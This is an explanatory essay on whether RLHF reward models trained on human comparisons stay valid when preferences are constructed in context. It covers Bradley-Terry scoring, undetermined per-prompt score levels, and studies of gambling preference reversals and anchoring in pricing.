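# Do learned human preferences transfer when preferences are constructed in context?

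## What a reward model assumes about the people it learns from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. Chatbot developers collect human judgments of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The developers then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots, and taught new behaviours such as a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. Chatbot makers still work this way. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data for reinforcement learning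 among the model's training text.

Each judgment comes from one person looking at particular answers, on a particular screen, under particular instructions. Developers then use the resulting scores to rank answers to other questions, filter training data, or grade a different kind of work. The scores transfer if they remain correct in the new setting, which depends partly on the reward model and partly on the people who made the judgments. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have gathered evidence that people often have no ready preference to report, and instead construct one while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. To the extent that the judgments behind a reward model come from such constructed preferences, some of what the model has learned reflects how the question was asked rather than the answers themselves.

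### One comparison, from click to chatbot

Suppose a contractor reads the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and two chatbot answers. Answer A compares light to a bouncing ball. Answer B is shorter and more exact. She slightly prefers A.

How a contractor records her preference depends on the rating scale she is shown. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie, which Anthropic used in its early work. In that work and others, the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. If one contractor rates A slightly better and another rates it much better, both answers become the same record, which shows only that A was chosen and B rejected for that prompt.

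Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier. Christiano and colleagues found this in some of their domains. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater can often tell which answer is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one.

The reward model gives A a score, r_A, and B a score, r_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns the two scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers A:

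P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of votes go to A, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The rule also gives the gap from the vote share. The gap equals the log-odds of preferring A, so a 73% share implies a gap of about 1.

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the clicks. The penalty for each click is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that click. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a click on A and 1.31 for a click on B. A click on A then widens the gap with a force of 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, while a click on B narrows it with a force of 0.73, the probability the model gave to A. If 73 judges in 100 choose A, these forces cancel and the gap stays at 1. A real reward model is a neural network that shares its parameters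 across all answers, so training moves it towards this balance but reaches it only roughly.

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on all the pairs, across 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, they took a language model, removed its last layer, and made it output a single score instead of a next word. The chatbot then answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n answers from an unchanged chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score.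 With either method, a contractor's rankings influence answers to prompts that the contractor never saw.

The formula assumes that each item has a latent strength and that people's observed preferences are a noisy reflection of it, as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), states. Christiano and colleagues likewise treated reward as a latent factor behind people's judgments. They compared it to a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Under that assumption, a reward gap of 1 gives a 71% chance that the judge prefers the option with the higher reward, and no gap raises that chance above 95%. The model therefore allows for error, but it doesn't allow for an answer's strength to depend on how someone asks about it.

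### What comparisons leave open even when people are consistent

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show how those answers rank against answers to another prompt. This limit is mathematical rather than psychological. Suppose the two sky answers score 2 and 1. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1 and the prediction at 73%, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B for any constant c. The comparisons don't determine this constant, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

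This is harmless for the original uses of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions differing only by a per-prompt term predict the same preferences, over both pairs and full rankings, and lead to the same optimal chatbot under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling also picks the same answer with either function. The InstructGPT researchers set the average score of answers written by their contractors to zero, because their training loss ignored shifts in reward. This fixes one constant for the whole reward model but leaves the per-prompt constants undetermined.

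A reward model that fits every within-prompt comparison can still misrank answers when a developer pools prompts. If the sky answers deserve 2 and 1, and two answers to a question about tax deserve 0 and −1, a model that scores the sky answers correctly but gives the tax answers 5 and 4 fits the within-prompt comparisons as well as the correct scores do. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four will keep both tax answers, which are the worst two.

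In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested the effect of tying a reward model's average score for each prompt to that prompt's average human rating. They used HelpSteer, a public set of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a term that does this. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the answers kept by the model with the term had an average human rating 0.118 points higher, even though the model without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%). The improvement was modest but positive in every matched pair of training runs.

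Existing reward models' scores evidently carry useful information about levels as well as within-prompt rankings, though the algebra requires only the rankings. The answers that six open models kept had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting from each score the model's average on other answers to the same prompt leaves every within-prompt ranking intact, but it lowered the kept answers' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, which cannot have required the scores to contain information about levels, so it presumably came from how the networks generalised. That information is not reliable across datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one part of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60% in a successor dataset, though some of that increase may reflect better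 answers.

An obvious remedy is to collect comparisons across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that no theory forbids this, and derives that, under simple assumptions, the gaps between answers to different prompts are larger on average, which should make them easier to judge. That may be right, but whether an explanation of the sky is better than a note on tax is an odd question, and a contractor asked to decide may not already have a preference.

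### Two pictures of the person answering

So far we have assumed that the judges have perfectly stable preferences. This relies on what decision theory calls procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained it by comparison with weighing in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). A person can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or by weighing each on a sliding scale and comparing the readings. The two methods agree because each object has a weight. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, while rating or pricing them one at a time is like using the sliding scale. If preference worked like weight, these methods would also agree. Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments in which they often disagreed. Some of these experiments found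 preference reversals, where a person ranks one option above another under one elicitation format (the way a judgment is asked for) and below it under a different format.

One view is that the contractor has a ranking stored in her head and uses the screen to report it. She may misread an answer or click the wrong button, but there is a fact she is trying to report. The other is that she builds the preference on the spot. In a joke about baseball umpires that Slovic borrows from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, two umpires think they are reporting something about the pitches. The third insists, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that she builds the preference as she answers.

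Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) argue in *Constructive processes in decision making* that people building a preference change their method midway, as they learn how the problem is laid out, rather than simply picking a decision strategy from a repertoire and carrying it out. One tactic Slovic lists is to ignore whatever the options have in common. Our contractor, with both answers in front of her, might notice that both get the physics right and decide on charm instead. If she sees answer B alone and rates it from 1 to 5, she has no second answer to compare it with, so correctness may count heavily. She could choose A when comparing the two but give B the higher mark when rating them separately, without any lapse of attention.

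Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles, not about every judgment. A contractor comparing a right sum with a wrong one probably constructs very little, but probably constructs more when comparing two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Lambert uses the poems in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course to introduce the kind of question for which developers turn to preferences because there is no right answer to check against. Much of what chatbots write falls between these two cases, so the share of constructed judgments in a given dataset is an empirical question.

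Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) take a middle position in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*. They accept that people's answers change with the task, but attribute this to changes in the strategies people use or the weight they give to each attribute, while the underlying values stay fixed. If they are right, there is more hope for reward models, because someone who knew how choosing and rating each distort the weights could recover the same values from either. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit makes no such correction.

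Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace how this came about. Reinforcement learning grew up around control problems, where a reward is a function: the same situation and the same action return the same value every time. RLHF put a model of human preferences in the place of that function, and took over the assumptions that preferences exist and that someone can measure them, although preferences drift. Lambert goes further in the lecture and holds that essentially none of the conditions under which theory licenses a single utility number are met in RLHF. His own textbook nonetheless calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. The two statements are compatible. An approximation can be good enough to improve a chatbot on average and still put particular answers in an order that another way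 of asking would reverse. (Whether a preference built on the spot deserves to guide anything is a philosophical question, for later.)

### Five things that can change

"Context" includes the task, the format, the wording, the alternatives, and the occasion. When a reward model is used, any of these can differ from its training, and so can the answers it scores.

- The items. The reward model scores prompts or answers that no judge saw. This happens every time, and developers watch for it. Lambert advises collecting judgments on answers from the current family of models, because each model writes in its own way.
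- The task, including the wording of the instructions. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers had contractors put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations they had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same answer to a dangerous request could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other.
- The answer format. Judges may choose between two answers, rate one, or press a thumbs-up button. Some datasets cross formats outright: their makers collect ratings, pair a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one, and train on the pair as if someone had made that choice. Procedure invariance is what would justify the step.
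- The alternatives shown. A chosen answer, as Lambert stresses, is only better than the ones beside it, and every answer on the screen may be wrong. Splitting a ranking of nine into 36 pairs takes for granted that the other seven answers had no effect on how the judge ordered any two (a version of what decision theorists call Luce's axiom).
- The occasion. The same person may answer the same question differently next week, or at home and not at work.

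The five changes above can alter a single person's answers. Changing the judges raises the different problem of whose ranking to follow, since two people who disagree may each have a stable one.

They can do so in two ways, and whether more data helps depends on which. Some variation is random, and the Bradley-Terry model is built for this kind. The contractor may be tired, or the answers may be so close that she picks almost at random. These errors fall in both directions, so averaging shrinks them. If the true share for A is 73%, the share among a hundred independent votes will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and among ten thousand by less than half a point.

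Other variation is systematic. Suppose 73% of people choose A when they compare two answers side by side, but only 40% rate A higher when they rate the answers separately. Ten thousand more side-by-side votes would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not reduce the 33-point difference between the formats. Mixing the formats does not help much either. An equal mix gives A a 56.5% share and a score gap of about 0.26, which matches neither format. That gap would be right only for a use that mixed the two formats in the same proportions.

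A milder form of the problem appeared in the InstructGPT data. The comparisons from one contractor's ranking of one prompt were so strongly correlated that, when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit. Treating each ranking as one unit fixed the overfitting, but it could not show how the contractor would have judged the same answers on a different screen.

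The usual test of a reward model cannot reveal it either. Developers set some comparisons aside, train on the rest, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. For InstructGPT, the researchers split the prompts by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts had not appeared in training, but the rest of the procedure stayed the same. In another experiment, they divided the contractors who judged the answers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, while the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores did not just reflect the preferences of a few individuals, but all five groups had ranked answers in the same format and under the same instructions.

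Systematic dependence on context can even raise held-out accuracy. If a side-by-side display consistently makes people more likely to choose the longer answer, length will predict their choices in both the training and test sets, and a reward model that has learned to favor length will look more accurate. Lambert lists a preference for verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models. Held-out accuracy can't show whether this preference comes from the readers or the display; testing that requires showing the same people the same answers in a different way.

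## Choosing and pricing the same bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked the same people to choose between bets and to price them. One pair was a safe bet, with a .99 chance of winning $4 and a .01 chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a .33 chance of winning $16 and a .67 chance of losing $2. Their expected values, or average payoffs over many plays, are almost the same, at $3.95 for the safe bet (.99 × $4 − .01 × $1) and $3.94 for the long shot. A cautious person could reasonably prefer the safe bet, and a bolder person the long shot. If procedure invariance holds, each will also put a higher price on the bet they prefer.

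Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to do otherwise. They had found in earlier work that people choose between bets mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amounts of money. When one bet has better odds and the other has a bigger prize, people should therefore tend to choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

### The three experiments of 1971

In Experiment I, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

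The 173 participants chose the safe bet about half the time, but 70% of them never priced a safe bet above the long shot they had compared it with. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 people never made it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because people who chose the safe bet rated their preference about as strong when they later reversed it as when they did not. The average ratings were 3.10 and 3.06, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

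In Experiment II, 66 students gave buying prices, the most they would pay to play each bet, across 49 pairs. The effect was weaker than in Experiment I, which used selling prices. People generally demand more to sell a thing than they would pay for it, and here the gap was mostly in the long shots. Selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Still, 46 of the 66 students made the expected reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. The bets also differed between the two experiments, so the wording of the price question may not account for the whole change. Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with selling prices even though standard theory permits none there. The theory does permit some with buying prices, because paying for a bet leaves a person with less money however it turns out.

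Experiment III was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen men, tested individually, played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings of up to $8. Each man went through the choices three times, and before the last, binding round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers. The pricing followed the same routine. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer after each man had named his price. If the offer matched or beat the price, the man sold the bet for that amount; otherwise he played it. Under this rule (the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which most later studies use), nobody gains by exaggerating. Asking for more never raises what a man is paid for a bet, because the offer sets the amount, and it can lose him a good sale. If he values a bet at $4 but asks for $6, he misses an offer of $5.

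Six of the 14 people made the expected reversal at every opportunity, and five more made it sometimes. The table gives the reversal rates in all three experiments as shares of choices rather than of people.

| Experiment | People | Price | Stakes | Long shot priced higher, after choosing the safe bet | Safe bet priced higher, after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
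| II | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the men out of their reversals. If gentler arguments failed, he described a money pump. Suppose a man prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. Someone could sell him the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for $4, and start again. The man would lose $3 each time without playing either bet. Six men changed at least one answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump, while two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. So most of the men accepted that they ought to be consistent, but they changed their answers under pressure, and the changes can't show which of the two original answers, if either, was the real preference.

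### Why prices favour the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by anchoring and adjustment. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for everything else. Probabilities are hard to convert into dollars, so the adjustment is rough and usually too small. For the safe bet this hardly matters, since $4 needs to come down by only 5 cents to reach the expected value. The long shot needs to come down from $16 by about $12. Someone who makes three quarters of the right adjustment in each case will price the safe bet at $3.96 and the long shot at about $7. (The anchor here is one of the bet's own numbers; an anchor can also be a number with no bearing on the option at all.)

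Choosing has no such starting point. A person who sees both bets can compare odds with odds and prize with prize, and may decide by either comparison. One man in Experiment III explained that his valuation of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". Another defended a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter mentioned that the chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds.

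The 49 pairs in Experiment II, where the sizes of the prizes and losses varied, provide better evidence than these remarks. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The difference in losses had no comparable effect on which bet they priced higher. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of .55 across pairs), but this ratio had no relation to what they chose (−.03). A single ranking with some noise added would not produce this pattern, because anything that made a bet more attractive would raise both its price and how often students chose it.

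A broader version of the explanation, called scale compatibility, is that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. If so, people who answer in probabilities should not inflate the value of the long shot in the same way. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 people. In one task, participants named a cash price for a bet. In another, they started with a sum of cash and named the chance of winning a given prize that would make them willing to exchange the cash for the bet. Reversals of either kind occurred in 48% of comparisons with cash answers and 27% with probability answers.

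Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and found that they looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing. That fits scale compatibility, although a shift in gaze could accompany a change in weighting without causing it.

The specific explanation that people set a price by starting at the prize and working down has weaker support. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had people set prices with a slider that started at zero for every bet, and avoided any mention of buying or selling. On average, participants still priced the long shot at 2.8 times the value their own choices implied. If each person worked down too little from the prize, and by a consistent degree, those who gave high prices for the long shot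 should also have given high prices for the safe bet, but the two prices were only weakly related (a rank correlation of .28).

### Real money and a casino

Economists had good reason to doubt the early experiments, because most participants gambled with imaginary money. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott tried to remove the effect with stronger incentives and tighter controls. They expected it to vanish or at least shrink, but it did neither. *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Kim and Hoffman, 2018) puts the rates in that study at 56% for the expected reversal and 11% for the opposite one, the same as in Experiment III. Grether and Plott also reported that paying people made reversals more common, though later work on response errors casts doubt on that increase.

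*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 volunteers completed it 53 times, taking one to four hours each time. They played with their own money, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip, and the largest loss was $82.75. The players included seven Las Vegas dealers and a mathematician. When players had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. They made the opposite reversal 10% of the time.

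The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, which test the rival explanation that people name high prices for long shots because they hope to gain from it or would rather play than sell. With a losing bet, either motive would work against the predicted reversal. But someone who anchors on a large possible loss will offer too much to be rid of the long shot, even after choosing it over the alternative. Players made this reversal in 76% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, and the opposite reversal in 20% of the remaining cases. This result is less secure than the one for good bets, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of responses, mostly those where a player treated one bet as good and the other as bad.

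### Do the choices themselves go round in a circle?

Reversals can occur without any distortion in pricing. Suppose a woman would choose the long shot over $5, $5 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Her choices are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle. If she reports them faithfully, she will price the long shot above $5 and the safe bet below $5, yet still choose the safe bet. Some theories of choice, such as regret theory, allow such cycles. The mistake would then be to assume that her preferences form a ranking.

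Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose someone chose the safe bet over the long shot but priced the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. She is then asked to choose between each bet and $5. If she takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, her choices are circular. If she takes $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot, and if she takes the safe bet over $5, she underpriced the safe bet.

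They attributed perhaps 5 to 10% of the effect to intransitivity, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's summary. Most of the rest came from overpricing the long shot, and some came from underpricing the safe bet. On this evidence, procedure invariance fails. The participants knew that they would play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so the random-offer procedure cannot have caused the reversals. But Loomes and Pogrebna point out that only the order of a person's prices affected her payment, so she had no reason to get the amounts right. Cash sums fixed in advance can also miss the narrow range in which a particular person's choices would be circular.

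### Random choice

People don't always repeat their own choices. When Kim and colleagues showed participants the same two bets twice, participants picked the same one about 79% of the time. Reversals might result from this inconsistency.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the idea. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that people misreport their preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. There are four possible results: the safe bet wins both times (a share a of the responses), the person chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher (b), the reverse (c), or the long shot wins both times (d). Under the model, ad − bc equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s), and (a + d) − (b + c) equals (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). Dividing one by the other removes the error rates:

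p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The value of p(1 − p) can't exceed .25 for any probability p, but the three experiments gave values between .27 and .32. The model comes closest when p is .5, but then the two kinds of reversal would have to be equally common, and in Experiment I they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of responses.

That rules out errors that are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. But errors can be lopsided, because people can overprice a long shot with a £50 prize by much more than a safe bet with a £12 prize. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which everyone values two bets at the same sum on average, but is less certain about the long shot. If 100 such people choose between each bet and a somewhat larger sum, and between the two bets, 12 or 13 will make circular choices in the direction that matches the usual reversal, and only two or three in the other.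 Random variation around a consistent ranking can therefore look like a systematic bias.

Testing this properly requires repeated answers from the same people. Loomes and Pogrebna gave 184 people a long shot with a .25 chance of £50 and a safe bet with a .8 chance of £12. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a series of cash sums, four times per sum. How often they took the bet over the cash gives an estimate of the sum at which they would choose each equally often, which is in effect a price inferred from choices. Each person also priced each bet directly four times.

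When the researchers compared the bet each person chose more often with the prices worked out from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the median of each person's direct prices instead, 118 reversed, 117 of them in the usual direction. 85 people priced the long shot above £12, the most the safe bet can pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. Taking the median of four answers should remove much of the random error, so random error cannot be the main cause of the reversals.

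Collins and James similarly concluded that randomness explains part of the pattern, but not the imbalance between the usual reversal and the opposite one when people answer in money. They fitted a model of random choice to their participants' answers. For cash prices, it predicted the usual reversal in 21% of comparisons and the opposite one in 20%, but the actual rates were 45% and 3%. The model predicted answers given in probabilities much better.

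### Markets, practice and discovered preferences

Plott offered a more hopeful explanation in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but may fail to act on them in unfamiliar tasks, and that practice, incentives and feedback gradually make their decisions match those preferences. Reversals would then be mistakes caused by inexperience, and the remedy would be to collect judgments from more experienced people.

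Market experiments provide some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that reversals became less common when a market with several participants replaced the individual pricing task. In repeated auctions, the opening prices tend to produce the usual reversals, but the reversals are smaller in dollar terms by the closing round. However, bidders also learn what other people will pay, so reversals could decline because bidders are discovering their own valuations or because they are moving towards other people's.

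Kim and Hoffman let 42 participants watch each bet played ten times before making any decision, without showing them other people's prices, and compared them with 35 who had no preview. The bets were almost the same as the original pair from 1971. Among people who chose the safe bet, 9 of 16 without the preview (56%) priced the long shot higher, compared with 7 of 26 with the preview (27%), leaving out ties. The samples are too small to show how large the benefit is. The preview had no clear effect on prices for the long shot, which is some evidence against overpricing as the whole explanation. Kim and Hoffman suggest that people exaggerated the safe bet's 1-in-36 chance of a loss until they saw how rarely it happened.

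Other forms of experience have done less to remove the effect. It persisted among Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, who priced each bet four times amid more than a hundred choices. They saw no results, however, so they had little to learn from. According to Kim and Hoffman, when Braga, Humphrey and Starmer had people play the bets after each round of decisions, the opposite reversal became more common, perhaps because people who had just lost on a long shot priced it lower. That does not look like the discovery of a stable preference.

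Agreement between formats also does not show that the answers have improved. Collins and James found fewer reversals when people answered in probabilities, but in that task people more often valued a bet above one that was plainly better. Plott's hypothesis is best supported where people see the results of their decisions, and a contractor comparing two explanations of why the sky is blue rarely sees any.

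### A scorer trained on prices

Suppose a developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on the prices given by Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, counting the higher-priced bet as the winner. Of the 181 people whose median prices for the two bets differed, 156 priced the long shot higher. The model would score the long shot ln(156/25) = 1.83 above the other bet and predict that people price it higher 86% of the time. Tested on prices from similar people, the model would correctly identify the higher-priced bet about 86% of the time.

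When the same people chose between the bets, they took the safe bet 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 for the safe bet. The scorer therefore predicts the wrong choice four times in five, and more pricing data would not make it more accurate. Its average penalty per choice is 1.61, compared with 0.69 for a scorer that rates the two bets equally.

A broad test might not reveal the problem. If one bet offers a better chance of the same prize, people will both choose it and price it higher, so the scorer will handle such pairs well in either format. Suppose these pairs make up 95% of the test and the scorer gets 95% of them right. The other 5% pair a safe bet with a long shot, where the formats disagree, and the scorer gets only 20% of those right. Its overall accuracy will still be 91%.

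A developer who had some choices as well as prices could correct the average error by lowering the prices of the long shots. Predicting what each person would choose is harder. Loomes and Pogrebna measured how much more each participant valued the long shot than the safe bet, once from her prices and once from her choices. The rank correlation between the two measures was .005. Careless pricing doesn't explain this, because the price differences for this pair of bets and for a similar pair had a correlation of .89. Here, the prices did not help identify who valued the long shot most, relative to the safe bet, when choosing, although Mellers and colleagues hoped that the same underlying values might be recoverable from either format.

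## Prices that follow an arbitrary number

People who price a long shot by starting from its prize use a number that bears on what the bet is worth, but in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave people a number unrelated to the goods on sale. At the first meeting of a market research class at MIT, they showed 55 MBA students a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and some Belgian chocolates, without mentioning the retail prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into dollars (25 became $25) and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. The sales were real, and these maximum prices went through the same random-offer procedure as the prices for bets.

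Depending on the product, students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107% more than the rest. The gap is wider between the students with the lowest and highest fifths of the numbers:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
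| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students nonetheless agreed on how related products compared. More than 95% put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the rare wine than on the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. A person's prices are sensible relative to one another, but their overall level depends on an arbitrary number.

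The agreement is weaker between products of different kinds. The six products form 15 pairs. Ranked by average offer, 11 pairs are in the same order in both groups in the table and three are in opposite orders, with one tie. For example, one group offered more on average for the chocolates than for the trackball, while the other offered less. Each group had only about 11 students, so chance could explain the reversals.

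Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not an exact value. Suppose a woman would find $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her range does not settle whether to pay $25 for the average wine, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her, and her later prices have to fit with that answer. On this account, her answers are consistent because she remembers the earlier ones, and they would have been just as consistent if she had said no.

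### The price of an unpleasant sound

The students might have taken any number in a pricing exercise as a hint about what a product costs. To avoid this, Ariely and colleagues then used an unpleasant sound, which has no market price and which people can hear before pricing it.

Researchers played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group about 50 cents, and asked a third nothing. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, pricing each length three times. People asked for an average of 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and 44 cents with no question. They wanted more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for the three lengths were about the same in every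 group. The groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds, in which both the noise and the payments were real.

In another version, 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, after a question about either 10 cents or $1. Bids for a minute of the sound averaged 67 cents after the 10-cent question and $2.11 after the $1 question. Over the rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but each group converged on its own level. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when, like the bidders in each group, they have all been influenced by the same arbitrary number.

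A third version tested whether early or late anchors matter more. Forty-four students priced three different sounds, with a new anchor question before each. The anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half the students and fell in the opposite order for the rest. The first anchor still outweighed the latest one at the third sound, where the group that had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while the group that had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first anchor's effect did weaken, as the difference between the groups shrank from 39 cents for the first sound to 18 cents for the third.

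### How large the effect looks now

Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment with goods at UCLA, using random numbers from a computer. When 79 students named selling prices, the correlations between number and price ran from −.11 to .21, compared with .32 to .52 in the original. When 78 students named buying prices, those with the highest numbers offered less than those with the lowest for five of the six goods. A further 108 people priced simple lotteries, such as a 25% chance of $100, and the largest correlation was .08. (People may well misprice a bet because of its own prize and still ignore a number from outside it.)

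The sound experiment has not replicated much better. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated it in 2014 with 116 people and found that the high anchor raised prices by 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The 29% increase was not statistically significant, so the result is compatible with a modest effect or none.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, did reproduce the effect for goods. In their first study, with 116 students, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents (95% confidence interval 12 to 26 cents). They suspected that earlier results had differed because of procedure, so they varied the source of the anchor (the student's social security number or a shuffled deck of cards) and the setting (a class or a laboratory). Neither change made a detectable difference. In a second study, with 82 students,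 describing the session as a class activity or as an experiment also made no difference.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, think the crucial difference is whether people can see that the number is meaningless. People may not regard a social security number as random, and Yoon and colleagues' instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the true price. Ioannidis and colleagues had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice, while the experimenter watched, to produce a price between €0 and €9.90 for a bottle of wine. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the selling price by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. That interval barely overlaps with the one from Yoon and colleagues' first study.

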